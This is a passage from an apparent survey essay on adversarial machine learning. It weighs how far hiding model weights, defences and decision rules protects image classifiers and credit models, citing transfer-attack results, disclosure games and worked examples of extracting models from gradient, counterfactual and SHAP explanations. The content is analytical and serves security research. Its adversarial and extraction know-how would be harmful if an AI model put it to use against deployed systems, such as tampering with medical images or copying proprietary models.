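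The retinal figure probably overstates the danger to a hidden model. The averages seem to include cases where the surrogate and the target were the same network, and all four architectures had ImageNet pre-training. Li and colleagues also give the limit on the perturbation as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, a tenfold difference that greatly affects whether a clinician would notice the perturbation. Their results suggest that perturbations still carry over between standard retinal classifiers, but they are weak evidence about an unusual one.

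### Hiding only the medical images

Hospitals have to keep patients' images private. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) tested whether this also stops attackers by trying to fool medical classifiers without any medical images. They used 100,000 ordinary photographs to compute *universal perturbations*, single patterns that an attacker can add to any image.

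The patterns were almost imperceptible. Against pre-trained Inception-v3 models, one changed the classification of about 80% of skin images and another changed that of about 50% of chest X-rays. A version designed to produce the label "normal" made the X-ray model classify 97.6% of images as normal, compared with 55.7% for a random pattern of the same size. Half of the test images were normal, so the random pattern had hardly any effect.

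Minagi and colleagues computed the patterns from the target model's own weights, so this was not a transfer attack. They showed that keeping the medical images secret gives little protection once attackers have the weights. They also suggest that attackers might estimate hidden weights, since so many medical models start from the same few public ones, but they did not test this.

Random initialization helped here too, though unevenly. At twice the earlier strength, the pattern from everyday photographs changed only 22% of answers on chest X-rays but 75% on cross-sectional scans of the retina, where a pattern computed from the medical images themselves changed just as many.

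### The worst case: a library of public models

In the medical experiments, the researchers trained their own surrogates, but many attackers would rather download one. In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who has every public model for the task but cannot train a model or run a query attack. They combined 24 public models with 11 attack methods to make 264 transfer attacks, which they tested on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets contain tiny images in 10 and 100 categories, respectively.

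Keeping an ordinary model's weights secret did not protect it. Under the strongest of the 264 attacks, its accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets, from 80% on clean ImageNet images and 96% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

This is a worst case because Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows which of the 264 attacks works best on the target. An attacker with no access to the target would have to guess, and most guesses would presumably do less damage. The researchers reply that an attacker who can make a few queries can use them to pick a good surrogate. That seems right for a clinic with a subscription, but not for a saboteur who gets only one attempt.

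Their defence, PubDef, relies on the provider being able to download the same public models as an attacker. The provider computes transfer attacks on a few of these models in advance and trains the target to classify the altered images correctly. For ImageNet, three surrogates were enough: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one trained to cope with blur and other kinds of image damage. The resulting model was about 62% accurate under the strongest of 264 attacks, although its training had covered only three of them. It lost 2 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. The best earlier defence with the same architecture was 36% accurate under attack and lost 17 points on clean images.

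However, PubDef depends entirely on secrecy. When Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the defended model using its own weights, its accuracy fell to 0%. They say the method is suitable only if the provider can keep the weights secret, which rules out software that runs on customers' devices. An attacker with enough money could also label a private dataset, train a surrogate that the provider has never seen, and perhaps get past the defence.

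Query attacks are also a problem. On CIFAR-10, a standard query attack cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8% within 1,000 queries. Adding random noise to every input raised accuracy under attack to 79.8%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%.

In effect, PubDef uses its weights as a key. Keeping them secret gives it real protection, much more than an ordinary model gets, but they are no easier to replace after a leak than an ordinary model's weights.

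### The average case: four commercial services

Real services differ from the models in these experiments. Outsiders don't know their architecture, their training data may run to billions of images, and they return several labels from a very long list. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent adversarial examples to image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. For each of two tasks, they applied 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method to 200 photographs, producing 36,000 adversarial examples. For object recognition, they trained the surrogates on only about 5,000 pictures in ten categories, though some started from weights trained on all of ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful if the correct label no longer appeared among the service's confident answers.

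On average, the attacks did poorly:

| Service | Average over transfer attacks | Strong random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 25.4% |

An attacker who picked a combination at random could expect the rates in the middle column, and a better choice raised them a lot. The simple one-step method worked better than more elaborate ones, which seem to fit the surrogate too closely. Using the one-step method with the best surrogate in the VGG family would succeed on roughly 45% of images against Google, 42% against Baidu, and 30% against Alibaba and Amazon, based on adding up the effects that Mao and colleagues estimated. An attacker who has learned which methods work can therefore count on a steady rate of success, though it is far below the 100% of the worst case.

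The results in the right-hand column make claims about transfer look weaker. For these images, the researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full permitted amount, and redrew the pattern until it fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 tries. This method used no gradients, yet it beat the average gradient-based attack on every service. The limit was 0.1, which left visible noise, and Mao and colleagues call the whole exercise a stress test. Some of the measured success therefore probably comes from degrading the image, which requires no knowledge of any model.

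The second task, labelling a face as male or female, has only two answers, so it is more like a choice between "refer" and "do not refer". Average success rates for this task ranged from 3% to 12%, depending on the service and the direction of the mistake.

These rates are low compared with those of query attacks. The query attack by Liu and colleagues did far better against Google, Baidu and two other services, though it was allowed only half as much change. The two teams counted success differently and tested years apart, but the gap is large. Secret weights seem to hinder an attacker who never queries a commercial service much more than one who does.

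### When the provider publishes a close relative

A provider may accidentally give attackers a good surrogate. Many companies run a large model on their servers and ship a compact version for phones or cameras, often made by *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer digits. In *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) tested what such a version reveals about the server model.

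They measured the damage in two ways. The first was the share of the white-box damage that an attacker can do without any queries. If a white-box attack would cut accuracy by 60 points and an attack through the surrogate cuts it by 30, the share is one half. The second was the cost of a query attack that uses the surrogate as a guide, with at most 4,000 queries per image. The results for a common architecture, ResNet-50, on ImageNet were:

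| What the attacker holds | Share of white-box damage without queries | Average queries | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | – | 2,559 | 38% |
| Small network with another architecture (MobileNetV2) | 0.35 | 1,841 | 57% |
| Same architecture, trained afresh | 0.74 | 650 | 87% |
| Quantized copy of the target | 1.00 | 12 | 100% |

A quantized copy is as useful to an attacker as the target's own weights. If the eye-screening company put one inside a portable camera, guarding the original would do little to defend against adversarial examples.

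Hong and colleagues found that Amazon's SageMaker Edge gave customers an on-device model that was functionally identical to the server model, and attacks that used it succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. Google AutoML's on-device model made query attacks no easier and helped only slightly with one kind of transfer attack. This was partly because the researchers could only approximate the downloaded model's gradients. The service also accepted only whole-number pixel values, so rounding erased some of the smaller changes.

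The exposure depends on how the developer makes the compact version. Methods that need little computation, such as quantization, keep it close to the original. Training a small network from scratch gives attackers nothing they could not have made themselves, but it takes more computation and the result may be less accurate. As a compromise, Hong and colleagues propose briefly retraining the compact version so that it responds differently from the server model. This cut transfer by 50% to 80% and meant that query attacks needed two to ten times as many queries, but it did not remove the extra risk.

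### Defended models

Most of the figures so far concern models that were not trained to resist attacks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on models with adversarial training, using ImageNet and limiting changes to 4 brightness steps out of 255. LGV, one of the best transfer attacks, succeeded 87% of the time against an ordinary model but only 2% to 3% of the time against an adversarially trained model that had been available since 2020.

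White-box attacks on the same models show how much of the protection comes from training and how much from secrecy. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard set of white-box attacks succeeded on 44% of images. Square, which queries the model, succeeded on 16%, and LGV, which needs no queries, on 3%. Against Swin-L, a large network and one of the strongest models tested, the rates were 26%, 9% and 1%. For these models, hiding the weights adds useful protection beyond that from training. It reduces the attacker's success by about two thirds if the attacker can query the model and by more if the attacker cannot.

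An attacker can recover some of the lost success by using a defended surrogate. Against Swin-L, this raised the success rate of one attack from 0.5% to 8% and that of another, BASES, from 1.3% to 12.6%. BASES combines several surrogates and adjusts the mix based on the target's outputs. But using defended surrogates against an undefended model cut the success rate of BASES from 81% to 18%. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the provider has used adversarial training.

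One defended model, a blend of a robust network and an ordinary one, ranked second against white-box attacks but did worse than several lower-ranked models against transfer attacks built on ordinary surrogates. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary network was the weak spot, since it resembled the surrogates attackers usually use. A provider who relies on secrecy should therefore also test against transfer attacks rather than infer resistance to them from white-box scores.

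The PubDef results look less favourable to adversarial training. The strongest public-model attack cut an adversarially trained ImageNet model's accuracy from 63% to 36%, about as large a drop as a white-box attack causes in a similar model. The two studies chose surrogates differently. Sitawarin and colleagues included 12 defended public models and counted only the strongest of 264 attacks. The adversarially trained model was itself public, so the surrogates may have included close relatives of it. If so, the low accuracy is further evidence that attacks built on a model's published relatives can do a lot of damage.

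### Does secrecy only work if the attacker guesses wrong?

These experiments suggest that secrecy gives limited protection. Attacks work well only when the surrogate matches the target, so hiding the design helps only if attackers guess it wrong. Most developers use the same few architectures, the same ImageNet weights and often the same public datasets, so the design is not hard to guess.

I think this is roughly right for ordinary models, with several corrections. A good guess about the design is less useful than the weights. In the ImageNet experiment by Hong and colleagues, a surrogate with the target's exact architecture did 74% of the white-box damage under the stronger attack, so hiding the weights alone prevented the remaining quarter. Under a one-step attack, the surrogate did only 34%. But even a surrogate based on a bad guess did about a third of the damage under the stronger attack,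 which is too much for a medical provider to ignore.

Researchers' matched surrogates also resemble the target more closely than most attackers' surrogates could. Bortsova and colleagues point out that earlier medical studies trained the surrogate and the target on exactly the same images. Such studies typically also use the same image preparation and training settings for both. An outsider who correctly guesses "Inception-v3 with ImageNet pre-training" would still have to match the images, preparation and settings.

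The results from commercial services also make it unclear what counts as a "match" between a surrogate and a service's model. Mao and colleagues expected pre-training to make their surrogates more like the services' models because it made the surrogates more accurate. In object recognition, attacks using pre-trained surrogates were better at making a service repeat the surrogate's particular mistake, but slightly worse at causing any error at all. For faces, they were better at both. Deeper surrogates were not reliably better or worse than shallow ones, and no architecture was best in every case. An attacker therefore cannot simply rank surrogates by similarity and pick the top one, and a provider cannot easily work out how exposed a given design is.

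An attacker who correctly guesses a model's defence regains only part of the success lost by not seeing the model's internals. Even with defended surrogates and feedback from the target, the BASES attack succeeded on 12.6% of images against Swin-L, about half the white-box rate.

How much a provider can hide depends on how it built the model. If a retinal model was built from ImageNet weights and a public dataset, almost nothing about it is secret except its exact final weights, and hiding those gives little protection against attacks that use a pre-trained surrogate. A tissue classifier trained from scratch on a hospital's own slides is much harder to imitate. Hiding which architecture was used adds some protection in both cases, but in the retinal experiments it helped less than training from unusual initial weights.

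### Attacks in hospitals

To use any of these methods on a hospital's model, someone has to alter an image after the camera or scanner takes it and before the model reads it. Bortsova and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. The first works inside the health system and stands to gain money. This could be a clinic that profits from unnecessary treatment, an insurer trying to influence reimbursements, or a drug company trying to make trial results look better. The second breaks in from outside. One investigation they cite found over 45 million medical images openly accessible on more than 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries, and imaging systems rely on old file formats and protocols whose designers did not have attackers in mind.

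Bortsova and colleagues present fraud as a motive for tampering with medical images, citing an estimate that fraud and error account for about 6% of the world's health spending. That figure includes honest mistakes and every kind of fraud, and most fraud needs no machine learning, since a dishonest clinic can already enter a false diagnosis code. They argue that tampering with the image may be harder to detect, which is plausible if auditors compare the code with the model's output. But someone who can alter an image in the hospital's system may also be able to replace it with another patient's, and hiding the weights would not prevent that.

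Attackers would also face some practical obstacles that the laboratory tests left out. The researchers fed altered images straight into the network, whereas a hospital's software may compress or resize them first. Clinicians often look at the image too, and Bortsova and colleagues found that in many of their tests the changes became visible before the attack was very effective. They conclude that medical systems may not be very easy to attack without the weights. But their pre-trained retinal model failed completely under almost invisible changes.

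These experiments cannot show whether anyone has attacked a working hospital model in this way, because Bortsova and colleagues, Minagi and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all attacked models they had trained themselves on research datasets. On the question of real attacks, Bortsova and colleagues argue from motive and opportunity.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that developers assess the risk by asking whether users have a motive to manipulate the output and whether they could change the input unnoticed. A clinic that earns money from treatments and takes its own retinal photographs meets both conditions. It can also query the model as part of its normal work, so the no-query experiments understate what it could do. Those experiments better represent an intruder who can reach the stored images but not the model.

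## Whether to disclose defences and decision rules

A provider that hides its model's weights still has to decide what to say about its safeguards. Both a clinic choosing an eye-screening model and an attacker would want to know whether the developer trained it to withstand tampering. Lenders and benefits offices face a similar choice about their decision rules, because applicants may change their behaviour once they know which factors count. Researchers have used game theory to estimate the losses from disclosure in both situations.

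### Does it help an attacker to know that a model is defended?

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) studied the effect of disclosing whether a model is defended, without details of how, which is about the least a provider could disclose. They ran nine transfer attacks on image classifiers, using 18 of 181 models as surrogates and the rest as targets. The attacker could not query the target. The table gives the targets' average error rates.

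| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

As in the tests by Djilani and colleagues, attackers did better on average when their surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On ImageNet, two of the nine attacks did not follow this pattern, but they were also the weakest. A defended surrogate did not need the same defence as the target, and a more robust surrogate did not reliably work better than a less robust one.

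Earlier tests mostly used undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with an undefended surrogate raised the error of defended targets by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack with a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the increase was 2.15 times as large with a defended surrogate. This matters to providers who rely on published tests of their defences, whatever they decide to disclose.

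### The disclosure game

Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice of model as a game. The provider deploys a defended or an undefended model, the attacker picks a defended or an undefended surrogate, and neither sees the other's choice. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. For VNI-FGSM, a version of the iterated gradient sign attack designed to transfer well, the target's error rates on ImageNet were:

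| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A provider that always defends its model can expect the attacker to use a defended surrogate, for an error rate of 36.41%. It can do slightly better by occasionally deploying the undefended model, because an attacker with a defended surrogate does less damage to that one (34.84%). But if it does this too often, the attacker will switch to an undefended surrogate and push the error towards 58.16%. The best mix leaves the attacker with nothing to gain from switching. If q is the probability that the provider deploys the undefended model, this means

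58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The solution is q = 6.40 / 29.72, or 21.53%. The error rate is then 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker uses.

If the provider has to announce its choice, it will announce a defended model, because the error with an undefended one would be 58.16%. The attacker then matches that choice, and the error is 36.41%, which is 0.34 points higher than if the provider had kept its choice secret.

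Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for all nine attacks on both datasets. Disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and gave no advantage in the other seven. When the attacker could choose among the nine attacks, as a real one would, disclosure gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet. They conclude that hiding a model's defence status benefits the provider and that even a minor disclosure can harm security.

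### Where the cost comes from

In this game, the provider that discloses reveals its choice and must also commit to a single model, whereas the secretive provider can randomize. Fenaux and colleagues state the single-model restriction, but it accounts for the entire disadvantage of disclosing. A provider could instead publish the policy "we deploy the undefended model with probability 21.53%" and hide only the outcome of each draw. An attacker who read the policy would still achieve 36.07% with either surrogate. In any finite zero-sum game, a player using the best mix loses nothing by announcing the probabilities.

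This again follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random draw as the key. The provider would have to keep redrawing, because an attacker could eventually identify a model that stayed in use all year. The policy would also be odd for a clinic, which might get two different answers for the same photograph.

Fenaux and colleagues report no error bars, so it is also doubtful that the study can measure differences this small. In the VNI-FGSM game, the provider's loss from disclosure depends on the 1.57-point gap in the bottom row of the table. If a defended surrogate did no more damage to defended targets than to undefended ones, the provider would have no reason to mix and would lose nothing by disclosing. This happened with the same attack on CIFAR-10, where the gap was 0.35 points in the other direction.

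The ImageNet tests used 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for a single model with an error rate near 36%. Averaging over models reduces this somewhat. The choice of models probably adds more uncertainty, since only 17 of the ImageNet targets were defended. If error rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, which is only a guess, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points, almost as large as the gap. Fenaux and colleagues tested three defended surrogates, and redoing the calculation with the other two gives similar penalties of 0.41 and 0.53 points. A small penalty on ImageNet is therefore plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

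A better argument for secrecy is that attackers may not know to use a defended surrogate. The equilibrium excludes this possibility because it assumes that they already know the table. An attacker who follows the usual practice and picks an undefended surrogate succeeds only 30.01% of the time against a defended ImageNet model. Telling this attacker about the defence would raise the success rate by 6.4 points, and by nearly 14 on CIFAR-10. But the advantage of secrecy lasts only until attackers think of trying a defended surrogate, and they would probably expect a security-critical product to be defended anyway.

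Defending the model matters much more than hiding whether it is defended. Against an attacker who knows whether the model is defended, a defence lowers the error from 58.16% to 36.41%. A clinic therefore has good reason to ask whether a model is defended, and the provider loses little by answering. Naming the exact defence could be riskier, especially if it is one like PubDef, which fails completely once an attacker has the weights.

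### When hiding a rule makes decisions worse

Loan applicants differ from the attackers in this game because the decision-maker wants many of them to succeed. *Strategic classification* is the study of decision rules whose subjects change their features, such as the number of credit cards they hold, to get a better outcome. In the standard model, the decision-maker publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A person with features x then picks the new features u that maximize

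f(u) − c(x, u)

where c is the cost of changing from x to u. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so people make the cheapest change that gets them approved if it costs less than 2, and otherwise stay as they are. The decision-maker anticipates this and raises the bar.

For example, suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose true credit score is at least 600. Applicants can inflate their scores without becoming any more likely to repay, and they will add as many as 75 points if that makes approval certain. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 675, everyone with a true score of at least 600 will reach it and nobody else will, so the bank makes no mistakes.

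If the bank keeps the cutoff at 675 but hides it, a small underestimate can do a lot of damage. If applicants think the cutoff is 670, those who need to inflate their scores stop there, and the bank refuses every creditworthy applicant who started below 675. An overestimate does less harm. If they think the cutoff is 680, only applicants who started between 600 and 604 wrongly give up.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the *price of opacity*. It is the rule's error rate when people respond to their own estimate of the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. They proved that in this model, secrecy can only turn approvals into refusals. Some of those refusals are correct, so the price is the share of people wrongly refused because of secrecy minus the share rightly refused because of it.

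One experiment used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform, to estimate how much hiding a decision rule increases errors. Simulated applicants could change six features, including available credit and the size of the loan, and each inferred the hidden rule from a sample of other people's results. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small. The increase was still about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples, far more than a real applicant would see.

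Ghalme and colleagues also used the platform's social network to model applicants who learn from their friends and friends of friends. One simulated applicant would have been approved on her true figures, but the lender had refused all but one of the people she could learn from. She misjudged the rule so badly as a result that she changed her figures and was refused. Secrecy therefore tends to favour people with well-informed friends.

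These results don't show that secrecy always backfires. Nobody in the study actually changed anything, and the "correct" decisions came from the platform's own credit grades, not repayment records. More importantly, the lender in this model is inconsistent, because it sets its cutoff for people who know the rule and then hides the rule from them. If applicants could learn nothing about the rule, the bank in the example could set a secret cutoff of 600 and make no mistakes. Ghalme and colleagues found that a lender who can predict how uninformed applicants will respond can again learn a good rule, and also constructed a case in which the price of opacity is negative.

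In practice, applicants usually learn something about an undisclosed rule. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that collected people's credit data to reverse-engineer the secret score of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Applicants may also rely on old information. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), people respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as students look at previous years' admission cutoffs. If each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it, the worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. This bound assumes the least favourable sequence of applicants, so the effect on an ordinary admissions office should be smaller.

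### Telling people part of the rule

A decision-maker can reveal part of a rule rather than publish or hide all of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this as truthfully ruling out some of the rules that people consider possible.

One of their constructions applies to the bank. Suppose the cutoff is fixed at 650. If the bank publishes it, anyone with a true score of 575 or more can reach it, so the bank wrongly approves people between 575 and 599. If the bank says nothing, applicants believe there is an even chance that the cutoff is 650 and an even chance that it is too high to reach. Half the chance of approval justifies half the effort, so applicants will add at most 37.5 points instead of 75, and creditworthy people between 600 and 612 don't try. But if the bank rules out half of the unreachable possibilities, the chance that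 the cutoff is 650 rises to two thirds. Applicants will then add up to 50 points, so the bank approves everyone with a true score of 600 or more and nobody below that.

A bank free to raise the cutoff to 675 could publish it and do just as well. Partial disclosure is useful when the cutoff cannot be set high enough. In another example from Cohen and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 2 and only people at 1.9 or above qualify. The best published cutoff is 2, which gives 55% accuracy. If applicants instead believe that the cutoff is probably 1.8, and the decision-maker does not correct them, accuracy is 100%, because everyone between 0.9 and 1.8 makes the effort to reach 1.8 and still fails. The decision-maker has not lied, but it's hard to see how this could satisfy a duty to explain.

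Finding the best partial disclosure also requires knowing what people already believe, and even then the general problem is computationally hard. More usefully, Cohen and colleagues proved that, for rules with a single cutoff, no disclosure policy causes fewer wrongful refusals than publishing the rule. Saying nothing never causes more wrongful approvals than publishing, and may cause fewer. Whether to publish therefore depends partly on which mistake is worse. A benefits office worried about turning away people in need has more reason to publish than a lender worried about defaults.

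### When fear of gaming justifies secrecy

People game decision rules when they gain from it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how they used their phones and paid them if its model classified them as, for example, having a high income. Revealing the rule reduced the predictive performance of standard models by 23% on average. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the eligibility rule for a social programme and the resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

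Both cases largely meet Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for a serious risk of gaming. Sending more text messages is cheap and does not make the sender richer. Cofone and Strandburg accept that automation can raise the stakes, because one rule may replace thousands of human decisions and cannot detect when people start gaming it. But they argue that complex models are often harder to game, since a person may have to change many features in coordination.

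To decide what can safely be published, they separate three links in a decision. Recorded data stand in for facts about the person, the model combines those facts into a prediction, and the predicted outcome stands in for what the decision-maker cares about. A parole board may want to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but use a model that predicts rearrest for any offence. Prisoners cannot affect that choice of outcome, so revealing it does not help them game the prediction, and it lets them argue that rearrest is a poor measure of violence. Revealing the data sources is usually safe too, because few people can tamper with official records. The risk lies mainly in revealing how the model combines the facts, because people may be able to change their behaviour to get a better prediction.

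Cofone and Strandburg think a decision-maker can often list the features without giving their weights. They point out that Canadian banks have published their measures of mortgage risk since 2008, apparently without trouble, because income, employment and liquid assets are hard to fake. The law already sets out the conditions applied by BOSCO, the software that checks eligibility for a Spanish electricity subsidy.

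The work on the price of opacity suggests a drawback to publishing features without weights. If a lender has raised its approval threshold because it expects people to adapt, creditworthy applicants need to know how much to change, and they can't learn that from a list of features. The list may even lead them to make changes that don't help. This is much less of a problem when creditworthy applicants qualify without changing anything.

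The legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky believe that gaming usually makes decisions less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg reply that some gaming corrects mistakes. A job applicant who changes their name to get past a racially biased model is gaming the model, but the decision may be fairer as a result.

They add that rules based on weak evidence are the easiest to game, so an institution with a poor rule can truthfully say that publishing it would invite gaming, while secrecy hides how poor the rule is. The alternative is to improve the rule. In Kenya, Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it was for people to fake each kind of phone use and built models that took that difficulty into account. Revealing the rule then reduced performance by about 8%, compared with 23% for the standard models.

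## What explanations reveal about a hidden model

An institution that explains its decisions but keeps its model secret gradually reveals the model through those explanations. Someone who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct it. How many they need depends on the type of explanation, the complexity of the model and what the service reveals apart from the explanations.

Suppose a lender takes two measurements of an applicant, x and y, computes the score 3x + 4y − 10, and approves the loan if the score is at least zero. An applicant with the measurements (1, 1) scores −3, so the lender refuses the loan.

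### Gradients

A gradient explanation gives the recipient the model's gradient for their input, usually as a heat map if the input is an image. The gradient of the lender's score is (3, 4) for every applicant, so a single explanation reveals both weights. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that a single explanation reveals all the weights of a linear model of any size.

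They also proved a result for neural networks with one hidden layer of on-off units. Such a network divides the inputs into regions and behaves like a linear model within each one, so the gradient is constant there. When the input crosses into the next region, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient jumps by that unit's weights. The attacker picks a random line through the space of inputs, finds the jumps by repeated halving, and subtracts the gradient on one side of each jump from the gradient on the other. This gives every unit's weights except for their signs, which take a few more queries to determine. For a network with h units and d input values, the attack takes on the order of h log h queries, regardless of d. An attacker who sees only the network's outputs needs roughly d times as many.

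The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, so Milli and colleagues tested a simpler method on those, training a copy to match both the target's answers and its gradients. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries without gradients. Copying a similar network for CIFAR-10 photographs took 100 queries instead of 10,000. But for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed to reach just 75% accuracy by only about tenfold.

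Attackers can also use gradients when they have no suitable images. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a systematic comparison of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, describes one called MEGEX, which generates its own inputs. On CIFAR-10, its copy of the model reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while an earlier method without explanations needed 20 million. Most service operators would still notice 2.5 million queries.

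These experiments gave the attacker the gradient as a full list of numbers. A clinician who sees a colored overlay on a retinal photograph gets much less information, since the display limits the precision and may not show whether each value is positive or negative. Smoothing the gradients does not seem to protect the model by itself. Milli and colleagues averaged gradients over many slightly altered copies of the input, a common way to produce cleaner heat maps, and found that the results helped the attacker practically as much as raw gradients.

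### Counterfactuals

For the applicant at (1, 1), the nearest counterfactual is (1.36, 1.48), which scores zero. The difference between the two points, (0.36, 0.48), is in the same 3 to 4 proportion as the weights because the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle.

The attacker can therefore use 0.36 and 0.48 as weights. The boundary must pass through (1.36, 1.48), where these weights give 0.36 × 1.36 + 0.48 × 1.48 = 1.2. The reconstructed rule is to approve if 0.36x + 0.48y − 1.2 is at least zero. This is the lender's rule with every number multiplied by 0.12, so one exact explanation is enough for the attacker to reproduce the lender's decision for every applicant.

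Many services return a counterfactual some way past the boundary to ensure it changes the decision. Suppose the lender returns (1.48, 1.64), which scores 1. The attacker still learns the direction but not where the boundary lies. *DualCF* (2022) gets around this with a second query, for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. If the service overshoots equally in both directions, it returns (1.24, 1.32), which scores −1, and the midpoint of the two answers, (1.36, 1.48), lies on the boundary. For a linear model, one such pair is enough to build a copy that always agrees with the original.

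The example also depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Explanations for people usually change as few facts as possible, as in the standard loan example where only the income differs. If the lender changed only y, the applicant would get (1, 1.75), which is one point on the boundary and reveals little about its slope without more points. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) proves that, in one setting where all counterfactuals point in the same direction, a rule with p features takes one query to find that direction and p more to recover the rule exactly. A risk score with a dozen factors would therefore take 13 explanations. A defendant gets only one, but defence lawyers who pooled their clients' reports might come close to reconstructing the rule. They would get only an approximation if the factors were whole numbers, such as counts of convictions,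 because the counterfactuals would fall on either side of the boundary rather than exactly on it.

For more complicated models, attackers can train a copy on the inputs and their counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, did this to small neural networks they had trained on public datasets. One network predicted from US census records whether a person earned over $50,000. An attacker who knew only how each feature was distributed copied it with about 93% fidelity using 1,000 queries.

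Another network used COMPAS, a dataset on 7,214 offenders in Florida, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The copies reached a fidelity of 87% to 89% with 100 queries and 92% to 94% with 1,000. Copies trained on 1,192 ordinary answers reached 71% when the attacker used the target's architecture and 85% when the attacker picked the best of several others. Knowing the architecture gave no significant advantage in the counterfactual attack either, so hiding it would not have helped.

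An attacker can copy a decision tree exactly under stronger assumptions. A tree applies a series of tests, such as "is y above 0.4?", that divide the input space into boxes. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker submits the center of the space and asks for the nearest counterfactual. If the center is (0.5, 0.5) and the counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), the tree must have a cut at y = 0.4. The attacker splits the space there and repeats the procedure in each part until it contains no counterfactual, which means that every input in it gets the same prediction.

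This attack also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. It typically needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the previous exact attack on trees, although in the worst case the query count grows very quickly with the number of features. Its main limitation is that the service must always return the nearest counterfactual and let the attacker confine the search to chosen ranges of feature values. A bank that offers each applicant one or two realistic suggestions meets neither condition.

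### Feature scores

Two common methods score how much each feature contributed to a decision. LIME makes many slightly changed versions of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain fairly among players. It starts from a reference input, switches the features one by one to the person's actual values, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

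For a linear rule, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the reference value. If the lender's reference applicant is (2, 2), the Shapley values for (1, 1) are 3 × (1 − 2) = −3 and 4 × (1 − 2) = −4. An attacker who submitted (1, 1) and knows the reference can divide each by −1 to recover the weights. An attacker who does not know the reference can work it out from a second query with different values.

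*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) is an attack for models that are harder to solve, and it uses the explanations to choose the next query. LIME reports the ranges of values that support a decision, so the attacker moves an important feature just past the end of its range and queries again. SHAP shows which features matter but not which way to move them, so the attacker has to try steps in both directions. The attacker then trains a copy on all the answers. The table compares some results with earlier attacks that produced exact copies without explanations.

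| Target | Queries by AUTOLYCUS | Fidelity | Queries by earlier exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 10 | 100% | 246 |
| Logistic regression, iris flowers | 100 | 100% | 644 |
| Logistic regression, census income | 1,000 | 99.8% | 1,485 |
| Decision tree, census income | 1,000 | 93.7% | 18,323 |

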